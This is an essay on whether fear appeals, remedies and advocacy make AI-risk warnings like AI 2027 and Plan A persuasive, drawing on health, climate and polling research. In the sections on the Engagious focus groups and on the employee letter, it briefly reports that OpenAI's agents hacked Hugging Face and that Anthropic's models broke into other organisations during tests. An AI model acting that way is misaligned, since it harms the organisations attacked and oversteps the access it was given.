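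Tannenbaum's team treated any statement about efficacy alike. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated statements that the remedy works from statements that the reader can carry it out. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, many from the same experiments as the earlier meta-analysis. (Dolores Albarracín co-wrote both.)

| Meta-analysis | What the fear appeal included | Comparisons | Average effect (d) |
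|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| | No efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | A statement that the remedy works | 81 | 0.35 |
| | Nothing on whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| | A statement that the reader can do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| | Nothing on whether the reader can do it | 104 | 0.31 |

Warnings had roughly twice the effect when they assured readers that a remedy works. Assuring readers that they could carry out the remedy had no detectable added effect. This favours forecasters with a policy to recommend, because they can argue that a treaty would reduce the danger, even though they can hardly tell a reader that signing one is easy.

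The result for self-efficacy is less secure than it looks, however. Of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used, only one, by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), varied the two kinds of statement independently. It had 40 people in each comparison, and its results are erratic. The warning worked best with no efficacy message (1.42), almost as well with both (1.22), and not at all with self-efficacy alone (−0.11). A statement may also fail to change what people believe about themselves, and changing that belief appears to be much more useful than the statement alone. Bigsby and Albarracín summarise a meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues (2014), which looked at whether people's beliefs had changed. Messages that raised confidence only in the remedy had an effect of 0.38, and messages that raised confidence in both the remedy and the self had an effect of 0.98. There were only seven or eight comparisons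 of each type, but the gap is large.

The averages in the table also come from different experiments, and those that mention a remedy may differ in other ways, such as their topic. A forecaster who has already written a frightening scenario needs to know the effect of adding a remedy to the same warning. Bigsby and Albarracín found 15 papers that tested this, with 2,166 people. The effect was 0.79, much larger than anything in the table. This may be partly because some comparison groups read that the remedy was ineffective or difficult, which is worse than reading nothing about it. The figure therefore probably overstates the benefit of adding a remedy to a warning that has none.

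### Intentions and behaviour

Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1960s about whether fear appeals are worth using, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Among American institutions, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

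Much of the disagreement is about whether success means changing people's intentions or their behaviour, which is harder to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to look for information and tell others. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour, and it found that the same share of people got vaccinated whether or not a flipchart about tetanus included a fear appeal. Bigsby and Albarracín mention an earlier meta-analysis that looked only at behaviour and found no reliable effect of fear overall. It found an effect of 0.31 where efficacy was high, though that figure rests on six studies.

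In their meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a threat improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour, while messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour. AI forecasters usually have no trouble conveying severity, since extinction is as severe as a threat can be. They have more trouble showing a particular reader that it could happen to her, and soon. A scenario with dates may help, although the experiments in the meta-analysis were not designed to test one.

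In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). If this holds for AI, a forecaster gains little by making a bad ending more gruesome and may gain more by using the same space to explain what would prevent it.

These results support the practical advice in Witte's model better than its psychology. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. A remedy may make a warning more persuasive because it leads frightened people to deal with the danger instead of their fear, as Witte thought, or because a message with a recommendation is more useful. Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone deciding what to publish.

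### Dire and hopeful climate messages

Climate change is more like AI than tetanus is, because one person's precautions make almost no difference to it. In the meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín, fear appeals about the environment or society had one of the smallest effects of any topic, 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The 0.06 average comes from 11 comparisons and may partly reflect how those studies were done, but it is a reason for caution in applying the health results to politics.

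The best-known climate experiment on remedies is Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They suspected that dire warnings conflict with many people's belief that the world is just and people get what they deserve. A catastrophe that kills innocent children doesn't fit that belief, so people may keep the belief by doubting the catastrophe.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *global warming warnings can backfire*, the first experiment measured students' politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. Half the students then read a news article that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology for cutting emissions. Blackman (2011), quoting the Freakonomics blog, says there were 97 students. Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire,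 new study shows* reports that the apocalyptic version made readers more sceptical, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world. The version with solutions made readers less sceptical.

In the second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, researchers had 45 people recruited online unscramble sentences before measuring their scepticism about climate change. Half got sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the other half got sentences that denied this, meant to weaken it. The abstract of *Apocalypse Soon?* reports that both experiments supported the explanation, and that denial in turn made people less willing to act on the problem.

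This work is thin evidence that warnings need solutions, though advocates often cite it as proof. Only the first experiment varied the solution, and fewer than 50 students read each version. One version had a dire ending and the other a hopeful one, so no student read an ending that included both the apocalypse and a way to avoid it. Plan A combines the two, and the experiment didn't test how readers respond to that.

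A much larger study suggests that dire messages are less harmful than Feinberg and Willer feared. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), including Willer, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant was given one of the 11 or, in the control group, a literary passage to read. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and willingness to do a tedious number-spotting task of up to eight pages, with a real tree planted for each page completed.

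One of the 11 exercises aimed to produce negative emotions. It raised sharing by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other exercise, but it also appeared to reduce tree planting. No exercise raised tree planting. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. None of the 11 noticeably lowered average belief in climate change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening messages generally cause denial. The negative-emotion exercise could still have lowered belief among people with strong just-world beliefs without noticeably changing the average.

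The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have had less time left to plant trees. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five exercises increased planting, but the one that produced negative emotions did not.

The difference between sharing and planting matters for AI forecasters because a frightening scenario can look more successful than it is. Forecasters can see how many people share it more easily than how many change their vote or their job, and an emotion that makes people share a scenario may not get them to do anything that takes more effort. Popular remedies can also fail to change behaviour. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of many strategies, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely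 promote this approach.

### When good news reduces motivation

Hopeful messages can also motivate people less than pessimistic ones. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding gave people either an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions or a pessimistic one about the lack of it. People given the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk, felt less distress, and were less motivated to act. They did not feel more capable of solving the problem, as Hornsey and Fielding had thought they might.

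This seems to contradict Feinberg and Willer, but their students read about what could still be done, while Hornsey and Fielding's participants read that things were already improving, which is a reason to relax. In terms of Witte's model, Hornsey and Fielding's message lowered the perceived threat without raising efficacy.

A positive vision of AI could prompt readers to act or make them complacent. Plan A's good outcome depends on a president making an offer to China that no president has made, so a careful reader should conclude that somebody needs to act. A reader who knows only that the *AI 2027* forecasters have now published a story with a happy ending might conclude that they are less worried. Stating the danger that remains, as Kokotajlo does for Plan A, makes that misreading less likely. Reports that governments or companies are already dealing with the problem are more likely to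 cause complacency than a plan nobody has adopted.

### Solution aversion

Witte's model includes whether a remedy works and whether people can carry it out, but leaves out whether they want it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay studied this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) and argued that people who dislike the solution to a problem become more likely to doubt the problem. Someone who opposes government regulation, and thinks climate change would justify a lot of it, has a motive to find the science unconvincing.

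In their main climate experiment, Campbell and Kay gave Americans the same scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with a policy response based on either government regulation or the free market and profitable green technology. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the statement when it came with the free-market policy, compared with 22% when it came with regulation. Democrats' answers hardly changed.

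Another experiment found the same pattern on the left. Campbell and Kay described violent home break-ins along with a proposal to loosen or tighten gun laws. People who favoured gun control were more inclined to play down the break-ins when the proposal was to loosen the laws. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. These samples are small for estimating differences within one party, so the 33-point gap may be an overestimate even if the effect is real.

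The experiment also doesn't directly answer whether to attach a policy. Both groups of Republicans read about a solution, so the 33 points measure the difference between a welcome solution and an unwelcome one. We don't know how many Republicans would have accepted the statement with no solution attached. An unwelcome policy might be worse than none, or Republicans who read only about the temperature might have assumed that regulation would follow and been just as doubtful.

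The second possibility matters for AI. Someone who reads only that superintelligence may kill everyone will probably guess that the author wants a ban. If the author would accept fast growth, new medicines and several competing companies, leaving out the recommendation makes the message less attractive to people who dislike bans. On this reasoning, Plan A's promise of triple-digit growth could reduce solution aversion among supporters of free markets.

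Plan A could make other readers harder to persuade. It would require the United States to accept a tie with China, which a reader who regards China as the main danger may find harder to support than domestic regulation. If Campbell and Kay are right, she might not only reject the treaty but also become more doubtful that superintelligence is coming. A forecaster who only wanted to persuade her of the danger would then have done better to leave the treaty out.

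As a rough calculation, suppose 40% of readers dislike the policy, and attaching it lowers the share of them who accept the forecast by 33 points. To keep overall acceptance the same, acceptance among the other 60% would have to rise by 22 points. The actual loss is probably smaller, since 33 points is the gap between a disliked policy and a liked one, rather than between a disliked policy and none. If the loss were 10 points, acceptance among the others would need to rise by only about 7. The calculation also counts every reader equally, but a plan that needs votes from both parties can't succeed if it loses most of one of them.

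Forecasters can lower the risk by offering remedies that appeal to different people. They could recommend whistleblower protection, a chip registry and a treaty with China, and explain that the forecast doesn't depend on any of them. A reader who hates the treaty then has less reason to dispute the danger. Amodei's separate defences for each danger work this way. Publishing Plan A's domestic measures separately, which has already begun, can bring some of the same benefit.

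Solution aversion changes what people believe about the problem. Readers may also trust a forecaster less for taking a side, even if they still accept the problem, but showing this would require separate evidence.

### From vaccinations to treaties

Most of the remedies in these experiments are things one person can do. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, 202 were about health. Someone who reads about tetanus, for example, can get vaccinated and be protected whatever anyone else does. A reader concerned about superintelligence can write to a senator, but the effect depends on whether the senator persuades others to pass a law, whether the law leads to a treaty, and whether the treaty holds.

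This adds a condition to Witte's account. Readers have to believe that the treaty would work, that they can do something to support it, and that enough other people will do their part. Psychologists call this last belief collective efficacy. Someone who is able to write a letter and thinks a treaty would be excellent may still see no point in writing if they expect too few others to help.

Vlasceanu and colleagues found that most of the effects in their study were limited to people who already believed in climate change. But a message about effective collective action was among the few that increased belief even among sceptics, whose initial belief was below 35 on a 100-point scale, though it didn't make them plant more trees. For AI, this suggests describing cases in which governments have contained a dangerous technology, such as past arms control treaties, as well as explaining how a future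 treaty would work.

A warning may be less persuasive if it admits that its remedy could fail. Plan A gives odds for its own adoption and success that a health campaign would never print in a leaflet. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the fear appeal cast doubt on its own remedy, for example by telling readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. The average effect was 0.23, below the 0.35 for messages that said the remedy worked but no lower than the 0.18 for messages that didn't say whether it worked. Admitting that a treaty might fail may therefore make a warning less persuasive, but no less so than offering no remedy.

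Telling people that the remedy will be hard to carry out looks riskier. Warnings that did this had an average effect of only 0.09, and the true effect could easily be zero. Ten comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest that the odds of adoption could discourage readers more than the odds of failure after adoption. A forecaster shouldn't hide either number, but it would help to explain, next to low odds of adoption, that they depend partly on what readers do.

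Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people had to do once (0.43) than something they had to keep doing (0.21). AI advocates can use this by suggesting one-time actions, such as asking a representative to vote for a particular bill, which takes ten minutes. "Support international coordination" is a standing commitment with no obvious first step, and most of the advice that Eli Lifland gave readers of *AI 2027* also required sustained effort.

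The experiments provide little evidence about how long these effects last. In about four-fifths of the samples in the larger meta-analysis, researchers measured the result on the same day. The effects were no smaller in the 27 samples where they waited more than two weeks, but a campaign for a treaty may take years. Participants were about 23 years old on average, and most of the samples consisted of university students.

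The comparison with vaccination may fit the main readers of Plan A better than it fits students. A senator who reads about the danger can call a hearing, introduce a bill or hire someone who understands AI. She has the self-efficacy that a member of the public lacks, so a specific recommendation addressed to her is much closer to the advice in a health leaflet. She is also more likely than most people to have firm views on China and regulation, so solution aversion is a greater danger. The same document may therefore need both a precise policy for her and a smaller request for the public. Researchers have only recently begun to test AI messages on either audience.

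## What AI warnings and proposals have done to public opinion

A warning about AI can get attention, change what people believe, increase support for a policy, or lead people to take political action, such as signing a petition or passing a law. It can do one of these without doing the others. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, for example, but we can't infer from that alone whether he believed it or what he did afterwards.

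### Extinction headlines and other worries

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. All participants were American except in the second experiment, where half were British.

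Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms, and another about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses.

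The question behind these results asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that people might be combining how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about each separately in the second experiment.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

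Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs that people reported after reading a few headlines. They also asked participants about AI policy and invited them to sign a petition, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk. None of their groups read a warning with a proposed remedy. Forecasters can conclude that warning people about extinction probably won't make them less concerned about deepfakes, but not that it will make them support a treaty.

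### Which warnings people would act on

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

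Messages about jobs did best overall, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures which messages people prefer, so a theme can persuade many people and still come last if the others persuade more. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can pull down its average, and mental health scored poorly mainly because of a single line about an AI therapist. A sentence about extinction is also a poor proxy for a scenario that takes an hour to read and tries to explain how extinction would happen.

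In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that measured willingness to act more directly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post about the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms, and extinction again resonated least. But reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Perhaps people find it easier to believe in a catastrophe when they can see how it might begin. If so, a detailed scenario has an advantage over a bare statement that AI may kill everyone.

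Job loss did worse in the British trial than in the American ranking. It was the harm people mentioned first without prompting, but one of the least effective at making them willing to act. The two countries may differ, or people may call a message compelling without wanting to act on it. In the British trial, anger predicted willingness to act but anxiety did not, so scenarios that mainly frighten people may do little to motivate them.

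Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions, since signing a petition is harder than saying one would sign it. The experiment was about AI's effect on the economy, not extinction. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention, though AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in these countries.

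### Warnings followed by policies

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to the choice that forecasters face. Engagious, a consultancy, held focus groups in late July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. This message began with familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies:

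- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" in each company
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The part of the message about catastrophe was less successful. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

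For the August round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks had seemed like conjecture in July but now seemed real. Participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

The summary gives no figures for this change. Engagious also added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, so the improvement may not be due entirely to Hugging Face. Still, an actual hack could plausibly persuade people who distrust the chief executives of AI companies.

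The support for policies is encouraging for anyone who wants domestic regulation, because it suggests that voters can back a kill switch without accepting a forecast of extinction. It is less relevant to Plan A as a whole, because none of the six policies requires America to slow its companies down for a decade or accept a tie with China. But some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A treaty may make regulation easier for them to accept.

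Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" message that opponents of regulation might use. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about exponential improvements in health, food production and the economy. Plan A's promises are at least as large, so its positive vision seems less likely to win over the public. The comparison isn't exact, because Engagious presented abundance as an argument against safety rules, whereas Plan A promises abundance with them.

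Two smaller studies by people interested in AI safety are less reliable. In *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These results are much more impressive than the quarter-point shift that Hoes and Gilardi found, but people asked whether a warning they just read changed their minds can easily guess the answer the researcher wants. Hoes and Gilardi avoided most of this problem by comparing the answers of people who had read a warning with those of people who hadn't.

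The other study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, bears on Richard Ngo's worry that describing a race with China reinforces it. In the study, 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough, and doing so may have raised their estimates. If so, describing a race needn't make people give up on cooperation. But 42 people from one online community are too few to show much, and they estimated how likely cooperation was, not whether they supported it.

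None of these studies compares a warning alone with the same warning plus a policy. The Engagious participants all heard both, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings with one another. An experiment could give one group a summary of *AI 2027*, another the same summary followed by Plan A, and a third something unrelated. Researchers could then ask everyone about the danger and the treaty, and check a month later who had contacted a representative. Until then, the case for adding a policy to an AI warning rests mostly on the experiments about health.

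### Polls on regulation and bans

Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, found that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI's growth, while 18% were more excited than concerned. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll published in March 2026, also found more concern than excitement, and seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

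How many people want to stop AI depends heavily on what else they can choose. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two approaches at a time:

| Choice offered to voters | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

The standards would require companies to keep their most advanced models from helping to create biological weapons or escaping human control. The ban would cover systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Under "no regulation", users alone would be responsible for illegal activity.

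Campaigners for a ban could truthfully report 63% support and opponents 21%, because support depended on the alternative voters were offered. The AI Policy Institute's interpretation, that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than demanding a ban, seems right. Similarly, support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safety rules and job protections.

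The survey's highest figures came from statements that voters were asked to agree or disagree with. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That sounds fairly close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards, though the ban would also cover AI that is more powerful than today's but not smarter than humans. Voters could also agree with the statement without giving up anything, and people answering surveys tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Similarly, the 86% who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" weren't asked to choose how it would work.

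The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause, reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. Many people apparently want AI companies to be more careful but haven't decided whether the companies should slow down or stop.

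Respondents in these surveys weren't asked about Plan A, and some results suggest that it would be less popular than regulation in general. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it, a weaker result than for most of the domestic measures. About three-quarters of voters in each party supported keeping AI from America's adversaries, but Plan A would publish the companies' training methods and let China nearly catch up. An advocate who cites the 78% support for mandatory standards as support for Plan A is counting people who might object to those parts of the plan.

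The surveys offer less information about whether people think action can work. The Future of Life Institute found that half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed eventually. Someone could make both predictions and still think a treaty would work if governments signed it.

Some of the liberals in the Engagious groups supported the proposed rules but expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. A forecaster writing for such readers may do better to explain how inspectors would catch a cheating company than to argue again that companies need rules.

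People are also more likely to see AI as a danger to society than to themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 40% of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, while 23% considered it that risky for themselves. In the health experiments, warnings changed behaviour more reliably when they stressed the reader's own risk, so this gap may help explain why so much concern has produced little action.

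Another explanation is that people care more about other things. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A senator can safely ignore a policy that 78% of voters support if almost none of them will base their vote on it. This may be changing, since 74% of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

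### Who read the three works

80,000 Hours says that millions of people read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it went "mega viral". It also had imitators, including *Europe 2031*, a scenario that Kokotajlo welcomed although he disagreed with parts of it.

It is less clear whether *AI 2027* changed public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it got short-term media attention but little public engagement, partly because people find exponential growth hard to grasp and so find the story unrealistic. They point out that few people search online for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But search data can't show whether *AI 2027* influenced the few people who write AI policy.

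Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. In July 2026, more than a year after the scenario's release, Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. If the scenario persuaded Vance, the effect on policy took a long time to appear, and other events in the meantime could also explain the change.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the beliefs of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

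The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

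The talk probably persuaded some newcomers, at least briefly. But the study had no control group, Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to him may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate was above 50% before the talk, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question.

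Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Neither question was about the treaty that the book recommends, so the talk could have made people more frightened without making them more convinced that a treaty would help.

Critics sometimes leave out the qualifications in these works, and a forecaster who publishes one vivid scenario should expect some readers to remember it as the only one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes both *AI 2027* and the book as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That is not a fair summary of *AI 2027*, which has two endings and whose authors expressed uncertainty about dates.

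Plan A has reached journalists and policy specialists. Axios covered its launch. Kevin Frazier of Lawfare plans to assign the plan to his students at the University of Texas and have them test their own policy ideas in the same way.

A common doubt about Plan A is whether it suits the politicians it is meant to advise. One early reader complained that policymakers neither know nor care about acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties that can't communicate with or affect each other. The reader suspected that much of the plan was too strange to persuade someone who spends most of the day on ordinary politics. Another reader answered that politicians' staff would probably read it, and that such work makes its authors more likely to be invited to advise. For example, if Kokotajlo hadn't written *AI 2027*, Senator Bernie Sanders might not have interviewed him.

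This reply explains how a document that few politicians will finish could still be useful. Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 is also consistent with it, though by then the subcommittee had other reasons to want to hear from an AI forecaster. If the main benefit is access, the document's stranger parts do little harm as long as its authors can leave them out when they meet a senator, but they do more harm if an opponent reads them aloud at the hearing.

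### The letter and Amodei's essay

Plan A came out in early July 2026, followed later that month by "Pacing the Frontier," a petition from AI company employees with about 1,000 signatures. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the petition asked for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with one another. He took OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsement of it as a sign that the companies were backing away from an unrestrained race, which until recently they had more or less said they would pursue.

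Signing the letter was a political act, and it may have carried some risk for employees. The companies' endorsement is harder to interpret. Asking for governments to be able to slow AI down is much weaker than asking them to do it, and a company can endorse the weaker request without changing its research.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. In January, Amodei had called a substantial slowdown unrealistic, so the essay was a real change in his public position, though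 it proposed nothing as strict as Plan A.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Plan A. The employees and then Amodei called for something similar within ten weeks of its release, but much else happened in those weeks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations during tests. Either incident would give an AI company's employees or chief executive a reason to want a slower pace, even if they had never heard of Plan A. Kokotajlo raised his own odds for Plan A that summer because of the Hugging Face incident.

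Opinion had also begun to move before July. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an AI safety advocate says a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, opened "a brief window of attention" among policymakers. The AI Policy Institute found its large majorities for regulation in June, before both Plan A and the Hugging Face hack. The letter with 1,000 signatures would have taken time to organise, so work on it may have started before Plan A came out.

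The AI Futures Project's staff and the companies' employees also belong to overlapping circles, where people have discussed slowing AI down for years. Kokotajlo, for example, used to work at OpenAI. The two groups could have reached similar conclusions from the same conversations, without one persuading the other.

Plan A may still have had an effect. The incidents may have made people look for a plan, and Plan A was available, as Milton Friedman's account of crises would predict. In that case both the hack and the plan were necessary, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them caused the letter. But the letter's organisers could have got everything in it, as Kokotajlo describes it, from other sources. Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, had already called for governments to act together to restrain AI.

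Testimony from the people involved would be better evidence, for example if the letter's organisers said that Plan A had changed what they asked for. A law that copied one of the plan's more unusual ideas, such as making companies publish all their training research or building American data centres in Mongolia, would be more convincing still.

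## Whether advocacy costs forecasters their credibility

A forecaster who campaigns for a policy might exaggerate her forecast, perhaps without noticing, because an alarming forecast helps the campaign. Readers might also suspect her of this when she hasn't done it. Comparing her forecasts with what happened may reveal a bias, which experiments measuring readers' trust can't do. But the comparison won't win back readers who have stopped listening.

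### Facts, options and advocacy

The political scientist Roger Pielke described several roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) summarises three of them. A pure scientist reports facts, an honest broker sets out a range of possible policies, and an issue advocate argues for one. On superintelligence, a pure scientist might estimate the chance that it arrives by 2030. An honest broker would also describe the likely results of a treaty, domestic regulation and a race, and leave the choice to the government. An issue advocate would tell the government to sign the treaty.

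Pielke objected most to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert claims only to report facts while steering people towards a policy. *AI 2027* disclaimed any recommendation, as Pielke's pure scientist would, but its authors chose the year partly because they thought society was not acting urgently enough. That is a small step towards stealth advocacy, even though they had no particular policy to promote.

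*AI 2040: Plan A* is openly a work of issue advocacy. It also partly fits the role of an honest broker, since it describes five options and its authors estimated the odds of most of them. But an honest broker would have developed all five in similar depth and would not have subtitled the document "The least bad plan we currently know of". When releasing it, the AI Futures Project wrote that it had now "tried out both forecasting and planning". Pielke's scheme allows doing both, provided readers can tell which of the two they are reading.

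### Experiments on scientists who advocate

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how advocacy affects trust in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They ran the experiment in the summer of 2014, according to an article one of them wrote for The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Each of 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional climate expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The mildest version reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Others discussed policy options, urged people to act, or recommended a specific measure, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

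Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Even then the loss was slight. Kotcher's team concluded that the choice of policy matters more than the act of advocating. Their paper, quoted in IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn't Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change*, suggests that one reason is that some people wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change. They could reasonably conclude that a scientist who recommends it doesn't know his subject. Similarly, a reader who is sure that China would cheat on any treaty may think Plan A is naive but not dishonest.

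A Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* notes that the experiment did not cover op-eds, rallies, advocacy by institutions, or subjects other than climate change. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light".

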